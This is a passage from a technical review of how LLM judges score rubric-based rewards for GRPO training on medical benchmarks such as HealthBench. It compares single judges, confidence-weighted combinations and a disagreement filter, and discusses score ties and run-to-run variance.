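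GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, which inflated the score of the policy it had trained. When GLM-5.3-Flash regraded the same answers, that policy's score fell from 33.9% to 30.8%, while the score of DeepSeek-V3.1's policy fell only from 33.8% to 33.2%. DeepSeek's policy then led by 2.4 points instead of being nearly tied.

The experiment didn't test explicit aggregation, so it can't show whether a weighted sum would be less sensitive to the choice of judge. Cao and colleagues found large differences in how judges prioritize criteria. Fixed weights would remove those differences, but not differences in how strictly judges score.

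Liu and colleagues then combined two judges, using the probabilities each judge assigns to the ratings from 1 to 5 instead of only the rating it prints. The average of the ratings, weighted by those probabilities, gives a score such as 3.7. The variance of the same distribution gives a confidence of 1/(1 + variance), and the more confident judge gets more weight in the combined score. If the two ratings differ by more than 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points, a separate filter replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the unfiltered responses in its group, so GRPO neither encourages nor discourages that response.

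| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, simple average | 0.307 |
| The same pair and average, with the filter | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same pair and weighting, with the filter | 0.364 |

Without the filter, neither a simple average nor confidence weighting beat the best single judge. One disagreement between two judges shows why confidence is a poor guide. The question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. An essential rubric item required the answer to say they should not, but the response argued that they could. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rated it 1.96.

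A rating of 4.99 means that GPT-4o-mini's confidence was almost at its maximum, so weighting by confidence would still leave a combined score of about 3.5 or more. The filter would remove the response from the update, which prevents the policy from learning to give such answers but also discards DeepSeek's correct judgment. Item verdicts would at least have shown which criterion the judges disagreed on.

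The filter removed about a quarter of the 25,600 responses from four runs with this pair, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those. GRPO would cancel this leniency if it raised every rating equally, but large disagreements on only a quarter of the responses suggest that it didn't.

The size of the filter's benefit is uncertain. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.330 with the 30% threshold, 0.273 with a 35% threshold and 0.314 without any filter. Moving the threshold changed the treatment of only about 3% of responses, so the drop of nearly six points looks more like variation between training runs than a real effect. The HealthBench intervals don't capture that variation, because they come from resampling test prompts, not from repeated training. On GPQA-Diamond, where Liu and colleagues did train with five seeds, the best combination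 scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, which isn't a significant difference.

### Telling close responses apart

A scale from 1 to 10 has ten levels, while a sum of 30 equally weighted yes-or-no items has 31, and unequal weights add more. But levels help only if the judge uses them. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) compares a direct score from 0 to 100 with a sum of rubric elements worth 0, 1 or 2 points each. With ten elements, the sum has 21 levels and the direct score has 101, but a judge that answers only 70, 75 or 80 would use just three of those 101.

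Judges tend to bunch their ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch cite *G-Eval* (2023) for the observation that a model may give most answers a 3 out of 5 and return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. In their tests on CHARM-100, Gemini 3 Flash instead tended toward the ends of the graded scales. Its rating was within one level of the reference label 85% to 93% of the time but matched it exactly only 38% to 58% of the time.

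The table shows how bunching affects a GRPO group of eight responses. The distributions are invented, and the calculation assumes that the responses' scores are independent.

| How scores are distributed | Pairs of responses that tie | Groups in which all eight tie |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of 30 equal items, each passed 70% of the time | 11% | Almost none |
| Sum of 7 equal items, each passed 70% of the time | 23% | 0.01% |
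| Ratings of 6, 7 and 8 given 25%, 50% and 25% of the time | 38% | 0.4% |
| One rating given 90% of the time, another 10% | 82% | 43% |
| A single pass-or-fail verdict, passed 5% of the time | 91% | 66% |

A holistic judge that uses only three ratings still gives different ratings to some responses in nearly every group. Groups where every response gets the same score become common when the judge gives almost everything the same rating, or when the code reduces a whole checklist to one pass or fail. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* therefore includes partial credit among its requirements for a GRPO reward.

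Partial ties are also a problem. If seven responses get a 7 and one gets an 8, dividing by the standard deviation gives the eighth an advantage of 2.6 and each of the others −0.4. If the 8 was due to chance in that run, the update moves the policy strongly toward a response that was no better than the rest.

Yes-or-no items lose information too. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* scored each item as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", which preserves the judge's degree of confidence. On one dataset, with Mistral-7B as the judge, averaging these scores put 75% of groups of responses in exactly the right order, compared with 31% for counting yes-or-no verdicts. With the stronger Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 85% and 63%. Much of the gap arises because the measure counts any tie between responses of different quality as a failure. For picking the best response in a group,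 Qwen's yes-or-no verdicts were almost as good, at 95% against 96%.

Reading probabilities can refine a holistic rating in the same way, and it needs no extra calls. With the filter in place, Liu and colleagues raised the HealthBench score from 0.295 to 0.364 by replacing whole-number ratings with confidence-weighted averages. This changed both the resolution and the weight of each judge, so the gain can't be attributed to resolution alone. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which Gemini's interface did not provide.

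A finer scale isn't always better. A weighted sum rises with each further criterion an answer meets, which may be why the policy trained with explicit aggregation in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* wrote longer answers. The finer scale is better when the next criterion adds something a patient needs, but a tie would do less harm when it adds a stock reminder.

### Variation between training runs

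A noisier reward could also make policies trained in the same way differ more from each other, but the evidence is thin. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that the medical appropriateness of the 4B policy trained on holistic scores varied by ±0.1 over three seeds, compared with ±1.5 for the policy trained on a weighted sum with adjusted weights. At 8B, however, the holistic policy varied by ±1.0 and the one trained on the ordinary sum by ±1.1.

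Itemized rewards can also be steady across runs. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* reports three ways of combining continuous item scores, each trained with three seeds. On a writing benchmark with a scale from 10 to 100, their results varied by ±0.3 to ±0.4 across seeds. The most accurate method, which limits how far any one item's score can separate two responses, scored 52.2, compared with 45.8 for the plain average, so the choice of formula mattered far more than the seed in this test.

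Three runs give a very rough estimate of spread. If the results follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 1.0 from three seeds is compatible with a true value between about 0.5 and 6.3. The difference in spread at 4B is large even allowing for this uncertainty, but it didn't reappear at 8B, so it isn't a reason to expect steadier training from holistic scores.
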